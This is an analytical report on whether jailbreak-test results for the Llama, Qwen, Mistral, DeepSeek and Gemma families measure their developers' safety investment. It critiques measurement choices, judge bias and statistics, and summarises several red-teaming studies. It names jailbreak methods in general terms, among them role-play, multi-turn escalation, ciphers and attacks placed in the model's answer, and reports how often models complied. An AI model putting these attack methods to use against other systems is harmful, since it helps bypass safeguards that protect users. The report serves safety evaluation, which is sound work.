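# Safety Tests of Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemma as Evidence of What Their Developers Invest in Safety

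## The inference from a model's behavior to its developer's effort

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run, modify and test it. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Mistral AI's Mistral and DeepSeek's models of the same name are all families of open-weight models. Independent testers send the models harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, and count how often each model complies. The results differ a great deal between families, and some testers read the differences as a sign of how much each developer invests in safety.

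Two reports draw that inference openly. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a Huawei study, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared 32 open models from thirteen families and wrote that the gaps between families can be interpreted as indicators of "varying institutional investments in safety research". Where newer Qwen models did better than older ones, they suggested that Alibaba's team might have an "increased commitment" to safety. Two months earlier, in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) at Cisco tested eight open-weight models and concluded that "alignment strategies and lab priorities" significantly influence how well a model resists attack.

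Both claims are more qualified than they first look. Alongside investment, Li and colleagues name a second possible cause, the "relative maturity" of a developer's training pipelines and infrastructure, which is general engineering quality and may have nothing to do with safety spending. Chang and colleagues write about priorities, which could differ between two labs with identical budgets. They also relied on the developers' technical reports as well as tests. They noted that Meta leaves much of the safeguarding to whoever deploys Llama while Google stresses its safety protocols, and used those statements to explain the scores.

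Both companies have a stake in the results. Cisco sells AI security products, and its report recommends that organizations buy such products. Huawei makes openPangu, one of the thirteen families that its own researchers, Li and colleagues, compared. They found the openPangu model less safe than Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than a year older, and called that surprising. If they interpreted this result as they did those of the other families, they would conclude that Huawei itself invests little in safety.

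The two reports rate Alibaba's models differently. Li and colleagues place Qwen3-Next among the three safest families. Chang and colleagues group an earlier model, Qwen3-32B, with Llama 3.3 as a capability-focused design. Both measurements may be correct, since the models are different. But someone using them to judge whether Alibaba invests much in safety would have reached opposite answers within about two months.

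### The five developers and their models in December 2026

Llama, which Meta launched in February 2023 according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), is no longer the company's main model line. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark without releasing its weights, and Fortune (2026) described it as primarily an in-house tool. Hindustan Times' *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI* reported in July that the Muse family would probably replace Llama eventually. Meta then released open-weight models under the Muse name, starting with Muse Glimmer in August and followed on October 15 by the far larger Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports Meta's statement that Muse Spark Open received extra safety training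 because others can modify open weights and deploy them on their own.

Alibaba is on the fourth generation of Qwen. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reported that the flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out without downloadable weights and that smaller versions would follow. On December 4, Alibaba released the weights of one smaller version, Qwen4-35B-A3B, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, according to *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

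Mistral AI, a Paris company, released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on October 29. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has about a trillion parameters, of which some 52 billion are active at any one step.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, announced V4.1-Flash in September. DeepSeek (2026) lists the model at 552 billion parameters. The company is phasing out the older V4-Pro and offering V4.1-Flash in its place until a V4.1-Pro is ready. The weights are under an MIT License (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). A minor update followed on October 17.

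Gemma 4 is the current generation of Google's Gemma models. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a laptop-sized version in June. In late November, Google DeepMind's documentation, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still presented Gemma 4 as the newest generation.

None of these models appears in the two reports. Chang and colleagues tested Llama 3.3, Qwen3, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3, and the newest model in the Huawei comparison came out in December 2025. Any evidence these scores give about effort therefore concerns work that the developers finished by the end of 2025. Meta has since moved away from the Llama line.

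### How a model comes to refuse

Training starts with a very large body of text, from which the model learns to predict what comes next. The result, called a base model, does little besides continue text and has no settled habit of refusing requests. Given a question about forging a prescription, it might produce an answer, more questions like it, or a paragraph from a crime novel, depending on what tends to follow such a question in its training text.

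That habit comes from post-training, the work that turns a base model into something people can talk to. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on example conversations, which can include harmful requests followed by refusals. Next they have the model write several answers to the same request, have people or a scoring model rate them, and adjust the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. This step can also train the model to refuse. Many developers add a further round that teaches long step-by-step reasoning, or they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Li and colleagues warn that such later training may degrade safety unless the developer treats safety as an explicit objective throughout.

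Developers can also use two safeguards outside post-training. They can remove dangerous material from the text before training begins, and they can build a guard model, a separate classifier that screens another model's inputs and outputs. With an open-weight release, whoever downloads the main model decides whether to run a guard model with it.

A default refusal is a released model's refusal of a harmful request when nothing has been added to the model or removed from it. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Common jailbreaks put the request in a fictional role-play, approach it gradually over several messages, or split it into innocent-looking pieces. Testers report an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful test prompts or conversations in which a judge, usually another language model, classifies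 the model's answer as harmful. A lower rate means a safer model by that measure.

Unlike jailbreaking, retraining changes a model's parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that people can retrain an open-weight model at minimal cost to change how it responds, and that its developer cannot recall it. The comparisons here concern models as their developers released them.

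### Effort, process and behavior

Safety effort is the staff, money, compute, data and testing that a developer puts into safety. Process is how the developer uses those inputs to write rules on what the model should refuse, hire people to attack the model before release, produce training examples, and decide whether the results are good enough to ship. Behavior is what testers see when they send the model a request.

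Outsiders can directly observe only a model's behavior, and they learn about the process behind it mostly from the developer. For example, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* states that evaluations found the closed Muse Spark's chemical and biological capabilities likely to be in the "high risk" category before safeguards, and that Meta then added several layers of mitigation and released the model on that basis. This account is useful, but Meta has the most to gain from a favorable one. Özcan and colleagues found that even where developers have safety frameworks, outsiders cannot verify that the developers follow them or that the frameworks work. Effort is even harder to observe. An announcement of extra safety training, like the one for Muse Spark Open, does not reveal whether the training took a week or a year.

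A model's behavior can be better or worse than its developer's effort would suggest. A lab might spend heavily on testing, find serious problems, and release the model anyway because a rival is about to launch. Another lab might get better scores for very little money by fine-tuning on refusals generated by someone else's model.

A test score is also limited evidence of a company's safety effort because it covers only one model. Meta, Google and Alibaba also build closed models, and their safety work on those may reach their open models late, only in part, or not at all. Conversely, a small Gemma model could benefit from methods that Google developed for Gemini, its closed line, with hardly any additional spending on Gemma itself.

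### The four premises

To get from a difference in behavior to a difference in effort, one has to accept four premises:

1. The measured differences between model families are real and stable.
2. They do not come from differences in model size, release date or training method.
3. They do not come from differences in content policy, the developer's rules on what its model should refuse.
4. The difference that remains rises with safety effort.

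The inference holds only if all four premises are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41 percent. If any premise is false, test scores are no guide to how much the five developers invest in safety, though that would not show that they invest equally. The scores could still be useful to a company choosing a model, which cares how often the model complies and may not care why.

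The inference assumes that the differences between model families are real and stable, which is false if their ranking changes with the prompts, the judge or the form of the test. In the Cisco tests, Gemma 3 had the lowest attack success rate of the eight models over whole conversations but only the fifth lowest on single messages, so Google looks like the most careful developer on one measure and a middling one on the other. Chang and colleagues caution that their judge may produce false positives and negatives and that a rerun may not give identical results. Li and colleagues had their judge classify each response nine times and took the majority verdict, which reduces random error but doesn't correct a consistent bias. Their judge was Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. This doesn't prove favoritism, but rerunning the comparison with another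 developer's judge would be an obvious check.

**Size, date and training method** are confounders, meaning that they differ between developers and also affect measured safety. The Gemma model in the Cisco report has about one billion parameters and the Llama model has 70 billion. The models in the Huawei study were released between September 2023 and December 2025, a period in which every developer could learn from what the others published. If the gaps between families close once testers compare models of the same size and age, the second premise is false and the gaps were due to size and age rather than the developer.

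Training method is harder to account for, because part of a developer's safety effort goes into it. Suppose a lab trains its model to reason at length in order to improve its mathematics, and the model also turns out to refuse more reliably. Li and colleagues do credit reasoning with a safety benefit, but in this case the benefit is a by-product of capability work and should not be counted as safety effort. If another lab spends a year devising a better way to train refusals, the new method is itself an investment in safety, and an analyst who adjusts for it removes what the comparison was meant to detect. So the premise has to mean that the differences do not come from training choices the developer made for reasons other than safety, and testers can seldom tell those reasons from the outside.

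**Content policy.** Developers do not all want their models to refuse the same things. Two labs with equally large safety teams might set different limits on drug chemistry or security research, and a test that counts every detailed answer as harmful would make the more permissive lab look more negligent. The third premise is false if the model families with high attack success rates are mostly doing what their developers intended. The reports do not rule this out. Chang and colleagues define a failure as a response that violates the model's own "intended safety guardrails or policies", but they tested all eight models with prompts from a common dataset. In the Huawei study, the judge applied a single safety policy to every model.

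Policy and effort are also hard to tell apart in practice. Mistral said that one release had no moderation mechanisms, and Meta told developers to tailor Llama's safety to their own uses. Either statement can reflect a considered view about who should set the limits, or simply work that the company did not do. A developer that leaves safeguards to its customers sets a policy and saves money in the same decision, and researchers cannot separate the two using an ASR.

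The fourth premise is that more effort produces better scores. Without it, even a difference that remains after accounting for size, date, method and policy is not evidence of effort. The premise is false if a little effort produces nearly the same result as a lot, or if developers spend most of their safety budget on things that a refusal test doesn't measure. For example, Alibaba developed Qwen3Guard, a safety tool good enough for Huawei's researchers to use as their judge, but none of that work shows in the ASR of a Qwen model tested without a guard. Effort can even worsen the score if a developer works to reduce over-refusal (declining harmless requests) and the model then accepts a few more harmful ones.

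More testing cannot settle this premise, because that requires a measure of effort that doesn't come from the test scores. The closest either report comes to one is Chang and colleagues' review of the developers' technical reports. They observe that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not acknowledge safety or security in those documents, and they infer from Alibaba's omission that the company gave safety less emphasis. Leaving safety out of a technical report is weak evidence of how much a company spends on it, especially for Alibaba, which has made a safety classifier.

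## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on which requests the tester chooses, whether they are disguised, how the model is configured, how many tries each request gets, and who or what judges the responses. Two careful testers can choose differently and rank the same models in a different order, and results tables often omit these choices.

### HarmBench and what came after it

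*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), an influential attempt to standardize these choices, counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers on automated attacks. It also showed that one overlooked setting, the length at which the tester cuts off a model's answer, could change the ASR by up to 30% under the simple text-matching judges of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues measure the attack success rate (ASR) in three steps. First, an attack method turns each item on a fixed list of harmful behaviors into test prompts. The list has 510 behaviors, 400 of them text-only, in categories such as cybercrime and harassment. Next, the model answers each prompt with 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), always choosing the most likely next token so that the same prompt gives the same answer. Finally, a classifier labels each answer 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if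 it doesn't, and the ASR is the average of those labels. The classifier is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that they retrained, except on copyright, where a program checks whether the protected text appears in the answer.

An answer counts as a successful attack if the model clearly tried to do what the prompt asked, even when the result is useless, such as malicious code that doesn't run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety training from its competence. The rule suits a question about developer effort, since a model shouldn't appear to have good safety training merely because it is bad at programming. Someone who wants to know how much damage a model could do would choose a stricter rule.

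HarmBench's list of behaviors has stayed in use longer than its settings. In the Huawei comparison, Li and colleagues used HarmBench as one of five prompt sets, but with each model's default sampling settings and a different judge. The 512-token limit is also outdated, because a model that reasons at length may reach it before starting its answer.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two ASRs can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. They argue that published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions.

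### Prompts and attacks

Testers label some harmless prompts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 prompts from another group's benchmark and found examples such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of ten prompts about political activity would clearly lead to a breach of OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A model that answers the harmless prompts helpfully gets a worse score than one that refuses.

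Mazeika and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by removing or rewriting requests that people often make for innocent reasons. But they started from the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, so Meta is the only one of the five developers compared here whose rules they used.

The attack success rate also depends on the mix of topics tested. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 gave harmful answers to about 2% of cybercrime attacks and 53% of misinformation attacks. Its overall rate was 12%, but a tester could change that figure substantially by changing the share of each topic.

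The choice of attack can matter even more. Li and colleagues report that one class of attack raised the ASR of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct from 0.6% to 96.5%. The model's family ranked among the three most vulnerable in their comparison, but a test without that attack would have given ByteDance a much better result.

An attack success rate also depends on which model the attackers developed their prompts against. Mitra used an automated search to evolve attacks against one Gemma generation at a time. The attacks produced harmful answers 12 to 34% of the time from the generation they were evolved against, but only 1 to 8% of the time from the others. If this holds across developers, a library of jailbreaks written against Llama will make Llama look worse than models nobody had targeted.

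### Settings, access and number of tries

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's first message. Some system prompts tell the model to refuse dangerous requests. A tester who includes one of these measures the trained model together with a paragraph of text that takes almost no effort to write. Testing without one better indicates what the developer achieved in training, but may misrepresent the product people use. Including a safety prompt for one family but not another could reverse the ranking of two similar models.

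Sampling settings determine how the software picks each next token from the model's probabilities. The main setting is temperature. A higher temperature makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often. Defaults differ between developers. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) ran small Llama models at a temperature of 0.6 and small Qwen models at 0.7, while Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini always produced its most likely answer.

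With one answer per prompt, differences in settings may matter little. Chouldechova and colleagues tried 49 combinations of settings on Llama 2 models and found that the average ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The number of tries per prompt can matter much more. If a model has probability p of complying on one try, the probability that it complies at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 98% when p = 1% and k = 392.

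The figure of 392 comes from a study, criticized by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which researchers compared their own attack with a rival one. They generated 392 answers per prompt for their own attack and judged the most harmful-looking one, which gave an ASR of 89%. The rival attack got a single answer per prompt and had an ASR of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 prompts mentioned above to a Llama 2 model fifty times each at high temperature, with no jailbreak. The model complied at least once with 83% of them, whereas the benchmark's creators had measured 31% with one try and a different judge.

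Allowing more tries per prompt can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A always complies with 20% of the prompts and never with the rest, while model B has a 10% chance of complying with any prompt on each try. With one try per prompt, A has an ASR of 20% and B has an ASR of 10%. With fifty tries, A's ASR is still 20%, but B's is above 99%. Model B is therefore safer against a user who tries once and much less safe against one who tries many times.

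Li and colleagues used a related worst-case rule. For each prompt set, they took the highest ASR that any of their reasoning-style attacks achieved. On models that can switch long reasoning on and off, such as the original Qwen3 models, they ran these attacks in both modes. The extra results can raise the maximum ASR for those models but can't lower it.

How a tester accesses a model can also affect the attack success rate. A tester who downloads the weights controls everything that happens between prompt and answer. With a hosted service, the operator may add filters, insert a system prompt or run a compressed copy. Pal ran most of the small models locally in compressed form and reached most of the large ones through OpenRouter, a gateway that selects a hosting company for each request. Pal acknowledges that this design can't separate the effects of size and hosting, and cites earlier work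 in which a local DeepSeek model behaved differently from the hosted version. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using downloaded copies of all their open models.

### How judges get it wrong

In the first version of the Gemma study, Mitra counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. The revised version, from November 2026, also requires the judge to label the answer harmful. The old rule overstated harmful success by two to three times for attacks run on the generation they were developed against, and by six to sixteen times for attacks replayed on other generations. On copyright, all four generations scored 100% under the old rule and between 16 and 34% under the new one.

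The old rule inflated the numbers for the four Gemma generations but didn't change their overall ranking. In other comparisons, it may change the ranking. A model that responds to dangerous requests with harmless generalities looks very unsafe if every non-refusal counts as a successful attack, but quite safe if only harmful content counts.

Even with a sensible rule, judges miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

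ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true share of harmful answers, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of one system's harmful answers and flags 16% of its harmless ones, while for the other system the figures are 90% and 30%. The whole 14-point gap then comes from the judge.

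False positives distort an attack success rate (ASR) most when models rarely misbehave. Several large models in Pal's test had an ASR of 1.8% on plain harmful requests, and Pal calculates that a false positive rate of about 1.8% would account for that entire rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) offers evidence that judges' accuracy varies by model family. It compared human ratings of 6,642 answers from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with the ratings of four judge models. On answers to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, in a sample where guessing would give 50%. These figures understate how well judges do over a whole test, because the human labelers saw only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals that are easy to classify. The difference between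 models is still a reason for concern, because it distorts rankings.

Adding more judges may not help, because on some behaviors in the same audit the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. As a partial remedy, the researchers selected the 41 HarmBench behaviors on which judges are most reliable, which raised average accuracy to 70%.

Mitra and Pal both checked their own judges. Mitra had a larger Llama model review 52 answers. It confirmed 34 (74%) of the 46 that the original judge had called harmful, and the two agreed far more often on whether an answer was a refusal. Pal had a person recheck a tenth of the answers and measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge was least reliable on the model with the highest ASR, where kappa was 0.71, compared with 0.91 for two of the models with the lowest ASRs.

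When a model reasons before answering, a judge has more text in which to wrongly flag something as harmful. Li and colleagues count a response as harmful if either the reasoning or the final answer contains harmful content. In *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guard models, the most balanced guard wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless reasoning and 15% of harmless final answers. Under Li and colleagues' rule, if the two errors were independent, that guard would flag 28% of harmless responses from a reasoning model, against 15% from a model that answers directly. The real figure is probably lower, since the two errors are likely to occur in the same responses. Reasoning models still took the top three places in the Huawei comparison, so this bias against them cannot explain their good results.

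### Whether a judge favors its own family

Qwen3Guard, the judge in the Huawei comparison, is closely related to the Qwen models it graded. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team built it from Qwen3 chat models, used other Qwen models to label its training examples, and collected some of the example answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models.

This familiarity could help or hurt Qwen's score. The guard may be more likely to rate text as safe when it resembles its own. It may also be especially good at detecting harmful Qwen answers, because the team generated many of its unsafe examples with a Qwen base model. The Qwen team also showed that Qwen3Guard can provide the reward signal for training another model to be safer. If Alibaba trained any of the tested Qwen models this way, those models had been trained to score well with the same guard that later graded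 them.

Researchers have measured family bias directly, though mostly on general answer quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families choose the better of two answers 9,312 times. To avoid mistaking a family's stronger answers for bias in its judge, they compared the support each family's answers received from its own judge and from the other judges. Every judge supported its own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 8.4 percentage points for Gemma, 7.6 for both Qwen and 01.AI's Yi, and 3.4 for Llama. Much of the effect was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge.

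The evidence on models judging their own answers is more mixed. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 judges favored their own answers, nine rated them too harshly and three were close to neutral. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites work in which only about half of previously reported cases of self-preference passed a stricter statistical test.

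Less research has examined whether judge models favor their own family when they rate safety. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health conversations, compares the harm labels of a GPT judge and a Gemini judge. The judges agreed on about 60% of GPT-3.5's answers and 62% of Gemini 2.5's, and the researchers take this similarity as evidence against favoritism. That conclusion is too strong, because if each judge were lenient toward its own family, the two would disagree about both families, and the agreement rates could still be similar.

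None of these studies compared Qwen3Guard's verdicts on Qwen models with human judgments. Awuni and colleagues' 7.6 points cannot simply be added to Qwen's ASR in the Huawei study, because choosing the better of two answers is a different task from deciding whether one answer is harmful. Other developers' guards may also be less accurate. On English answers, the Qwen team reports an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms, with 100 as perfect) of 83.7 for a mid-sized Qwen3Guard, 70.7 for Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 65.9 for Google's largest ShieldGemma. If these figures from Alibaba's own evaluations are roughly right, switching guards would replace a possible bias with more errors. Having people label a few hundred answers from each model family would be a better check.

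### How large a gap has to be

Even with a perfect judge, an ASR from a limited number of prompts is partly luck. Its standard error, the typical size of that luck, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the ASR and n the number of prompts. Suppose two models each receive 1,024 prompts, and one gives 130 harmful answers (12.70%) while the other gives 157 (15.33%). The standard errors are 1.04 and 1.13 percentage points. For the difference between two independent samples, one squares the standard errors, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 1.53. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.0 points. The observed difference is 2.6 points, so the test has not established which model is safer.

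Testers usually send every model the same prompts, so the samples aren't independent and the margin may be smaller. If the two models gave different verdicts on only 151 of the 1,024 prompts, the margin would fall to about 2.3 points, and the 2.6-point difference would count as established. Checking this requires the results for each prompt, which a table of overall rates doesn't contain. With fewer prompts, the difference between models must be much larger to count as established. Pal's margins for a single model's ASR reach 5 points with 400 prompts and 11 points for a single topic with 80. None of these margins accounts for judge error.

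Percentage points also mislead when models start from different ASRs. An alternative is to compare odds, the probability of a harmful answer divided by the probability of a harmless one. Researchers usually take the natural logarithm of the odds, and adding 2.3 to it multiplies the odds by about ten. If a jailbreak has this effect on a model with an ASR of 1%, the odds rise from 1/99 to 10/99, which is an ASR of about 9%. For a model with an ASR of 5%, the odds rise from 1/19 to 10/19, an ASR of about 34%. The change in log-odds is the same, but the first model's ASR rises by 8 points and the second's by 29, so in percentage points the jailbreak seems to have hurt the second model more than three times as much.

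Pal found this pattern in real models. Across twelve of them, wrapping plain requests in published jailbreaks raised the ASR by 7.6 to 59.0 percentage points, but the shift in log-odds was always between 1.7 and 2.9. The choice of scale can change which developer does better. Llama 3.1 70B's ASR went from 3.4 to 17.4%, and Qwen2.5 72B's from 1.8 to 12.6%. Llama's rose more in percentage points (14.0 against 10.8), but Qwen's rose more in log-odds (2.06 against 1.79). Neither result is firm, since Qwen's starting rate of 1.8% amounts to about seven harmful answers out of 400.

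## What the comparisons of model families found

Five comparisons are detailed enough to place at least one of the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemma families. Researchers at Cisco and Huawei ran two of them, academic groups in Qatar and China ran two more, and the US government ran the fifth, on DeepSeek alone. Gemma usually does well and Mistral usually does badly, but Qwen ranks anywhere from first to last. Because the comparisons use different prompts, attacks and judges, roughly the same order in each would be good evidence for the first premise, that the differences between the families are real and stable.

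### Single messages and whole conversations

At Cisco, Chang and colleagues sent eight open-weight models 1,024 single-turn prompts each, so that every test ended after one message and one answer. They sampled the prompts to balance types of threat and attack techniques; 65 of them, for instance, concerned malicious code. In the multi-turn tests, another language model acted as the attacker and kept the conversation going, using five strategies that included role-play and gradual escalation. These are the ASRs, sorted by the multi-turn result:

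| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.9 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.5 |
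| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.8 |

Every model did worse in conversation, with the rate rising by a factor of between 1.7 (Gemma) and 8.5 (Phi-4). These increases are a little smaller than the twofold to tenfold range in Chang and colleagues' summary.

On single messages, Qwen3-32B did best among the five families and Mistral Large 2 did worst. The worked example above used the Qwen and Gemma rates, and the gap between them was too small to establish which model was safer. By the same calculation, the gaps between Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek are also too small. The gaps between Mistral and the other four are large enough to establish a difference, though only just in DeepSeek's case.

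In conversation, the Gemma model, by far the smallest of the eight, had a rate 54 points lower than DeepSeek, the next best of the five families. The other four families had rates between 80 and 93%. Gemma had the lowest rate and Mistral the highest under each of the five strategies, so their places don't depend on the mix of strategies, but the order of the other three does. DeepSeek had the second-lowest rate of the five families under four strategies, but when the attacker responded to refusals by reframing the request, its rate (82.4%) was slightly higher than those of Qwen and Llama (both 81.8%).

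Chang and colleagues base much of their conclusion about lab priorities on the last column, treating a large gap between the two rates as a sign that the developer put capabilities first. But the comparison changes on the log-odds scale, which allows for different starting rates. On that scale, moving from single messages to conversations shifted DeepSeek V3.1 and Phi-4 by the same amount, about 2.9, even though their gaps are 61.6 and 47.9 points. Qwen has the largest gap in points, but Mistral has the largest log-odds shift. Gemma's shift is still by far the smallest, at 0.7.

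### Scoring a model by its worst result

The Huawei comparison covers more models and ranks them by a harsher rule. Li and colleagues ran 32 open models on about 22,000 prompts from five public sets: AdvBench, XSTest, HarmBench, SorryBench and StrongREJECT. SorryBench and StrongREJECT include 56 jailbreak techniques. The researchers then added four versions of reasoning-style attacks, with weaker or stronger wording placed in either the user's prompt or the model's answer. A model's overall score is the average of its worst-case attack success rates on the five sets.

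For example, under the strongest attack on AdvBench, none of GPT-OSS-120B's responses were harmful when it reasoned at length, but 35.2% were when it answered quickly. A score based on typical use might be close to zero, but under this rule it is at least 35.2%.

Attacks in the user's prompt raised the average ASR by only 3 to 5 points, while attacks in the model's answer raised it by 35 to 41. The highest rate therefore usually came from an attack in the answer, so under this rule the ranking mostly reflects how well models resist such attacks. The test is relevant because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can attempt one. But Li and colleagues note that developers typically don't train their models to resist these attacks, so a developer could have worked hard on safety for ordinary requests and still get a poor score.

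By this measure the safest families were OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3. The most vulnerable were ByteDance's Seed-OSS, Mistral v0.3 and the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its larger R1. Llama 3.1 was in neither group.

Safety varied widely within families, most of all within Qwen. Alibaba made two versions of Qwen3-Next from the same base model, one that reasons before it answers (Thinking) and one that answers directly (Instruct). The Thinking version was the second safest of all 32 models. The Instruct version did worse than the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models. It also did worse than Ministral-3-14B, a small Mistral model from December 2025, although Qwen was the second-safest family and Mistral v0.3 was among the three weakest.

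Li and colleagues also give separate SorryBench figures for nine reasoning models under the strongest attack in the answer. The share of harmful responses ranged from 10.5% for Qwen3-Next-Thinking to 43.8% for Seed-OSS. It was 39.1% for Qwen3-32B, the model that Cisco tested. Five of the nine were Qwen models, and their results covered most of that range.

The original Qwen3 models can switch long reasoning on and off, and the rule takes the worse result of the two modes. This may account for some of Qwen3-Next's advantage over them, but it can't account for all of it. With long reasoning on in both, Qwen3-30B-A3B had a rate of 35.0% on SorryBench and its July 2025 successor had a rate of 15.2%.

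Turning on reasoning can raise the measured rate of harmful responses even without an added attack. Qwen3-32B gave harmful responses to 7.0% of the SorryBench prompts when it answered directly and 21.9% when it reasoned first, partly because the judge also counts harmful text in the reasoning. A tester who turns reasoning on could therefore report a rate about three times as high as one who leaves it off.

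### The same Qwen models near the top and near the bottom

Qwen's best and worst results both involve Qwen3.5, a more recent generation. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results into nine areas, each scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. One area, jailbreak robustness, averages three tests: known jailbreak prompts, requests in cipher, and prompts that an attacker model keeps rewriting. Of the twenty models with the best overall scores, five were Qwen3.5 models, and they took the top five places in this area, scoring 98.6 to 99.5. Gemma 4 31B scored 73.6, DeepSeek-R1 51.8 and Llama 3.3 70B 47.8. No Mistral model was among the twenty.

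A second area, safety alignment, measures how models handle harmful or policy-violating content on a wide range of topics. The ranking here is nearly reversed. Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 97.4 and Llama 3.3 scored 94.1, while the Qwen3.5 models had the five lowest scores of the twenty, between 85.2 and 86.6. Deniz and colleagues rescored the whole evaluation with two general-purpose judges and report near-perfect agreement on the area scores, so a single unusual judge is unlikely to explain the results.

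This may be because Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 specifically against well-known jailbreaks. There is no direct evidence of that, but Deniz and colleagues compare current safety training in general to overfitting, in which a model learns little beyond its training examples. Jailbreak robustness was the most uneven of their nine areas. On average, 47 points separated a model's best category from its worst within the same test. A score of 99 on three jailbreak tests may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would do on a fourth.

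Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *JailBound*. They trained a model to write new jailbreak prompts for combinations of risk category, setting (such as healthcare or finance) and attack type. They then tested 46 models from thirteen families, generally with 169 attacks in each setting, one for each combination of risk category and attack type. Qwen3.5-9B gave harmful answers to 35.4% of the new prompts. The same model had scored 98.8 for jailbreak robustness in the tests by Deniz and colleagues, which means only about 1% of those attacks had succeeded.

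Differences in the prompts probably explain much of this gap. The known-jailbreak test in aiXamine is based on AdvBench, which has been public since 2023. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B, an older model, gave harmful answers to 0.9% of AdvBench prompts but to 16.4% of their own prompts. The two studies also used different judges. Both results could be right, but the first alone would suggest that Qwen3.5-9B is one of the best-defended models available, while the second puts it among the weaker models of its size.

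Wu and colleagues next used access to a model's weights to strengthen the prompts. In one experiment they tuned the prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and sent them to other models. Qwen3.5-9B gave harmful answers 60.6% of the time, compared with 44.4% for Mistral 7B and 41.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning on a Qwen model may have made the prompts work better on other Qwen models, but Qwen2.5-7B, from the same generation as the model used for tuning, had a rate of 41.9%, close to Llama's.

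### Where Mistral 7B does well

In their main comparison, Wu and colleagues strengthened the prompts separately against each model and included only models with six to nine billion parameters. Mistral 7B was the least vulnerable of the eleven, with an average ASR of 42.5%, compared with 50.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 52.8% for a Gemma model and 54.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. This contradicts the other studies, in which Mistral's models usually rank near the bottom for safety.

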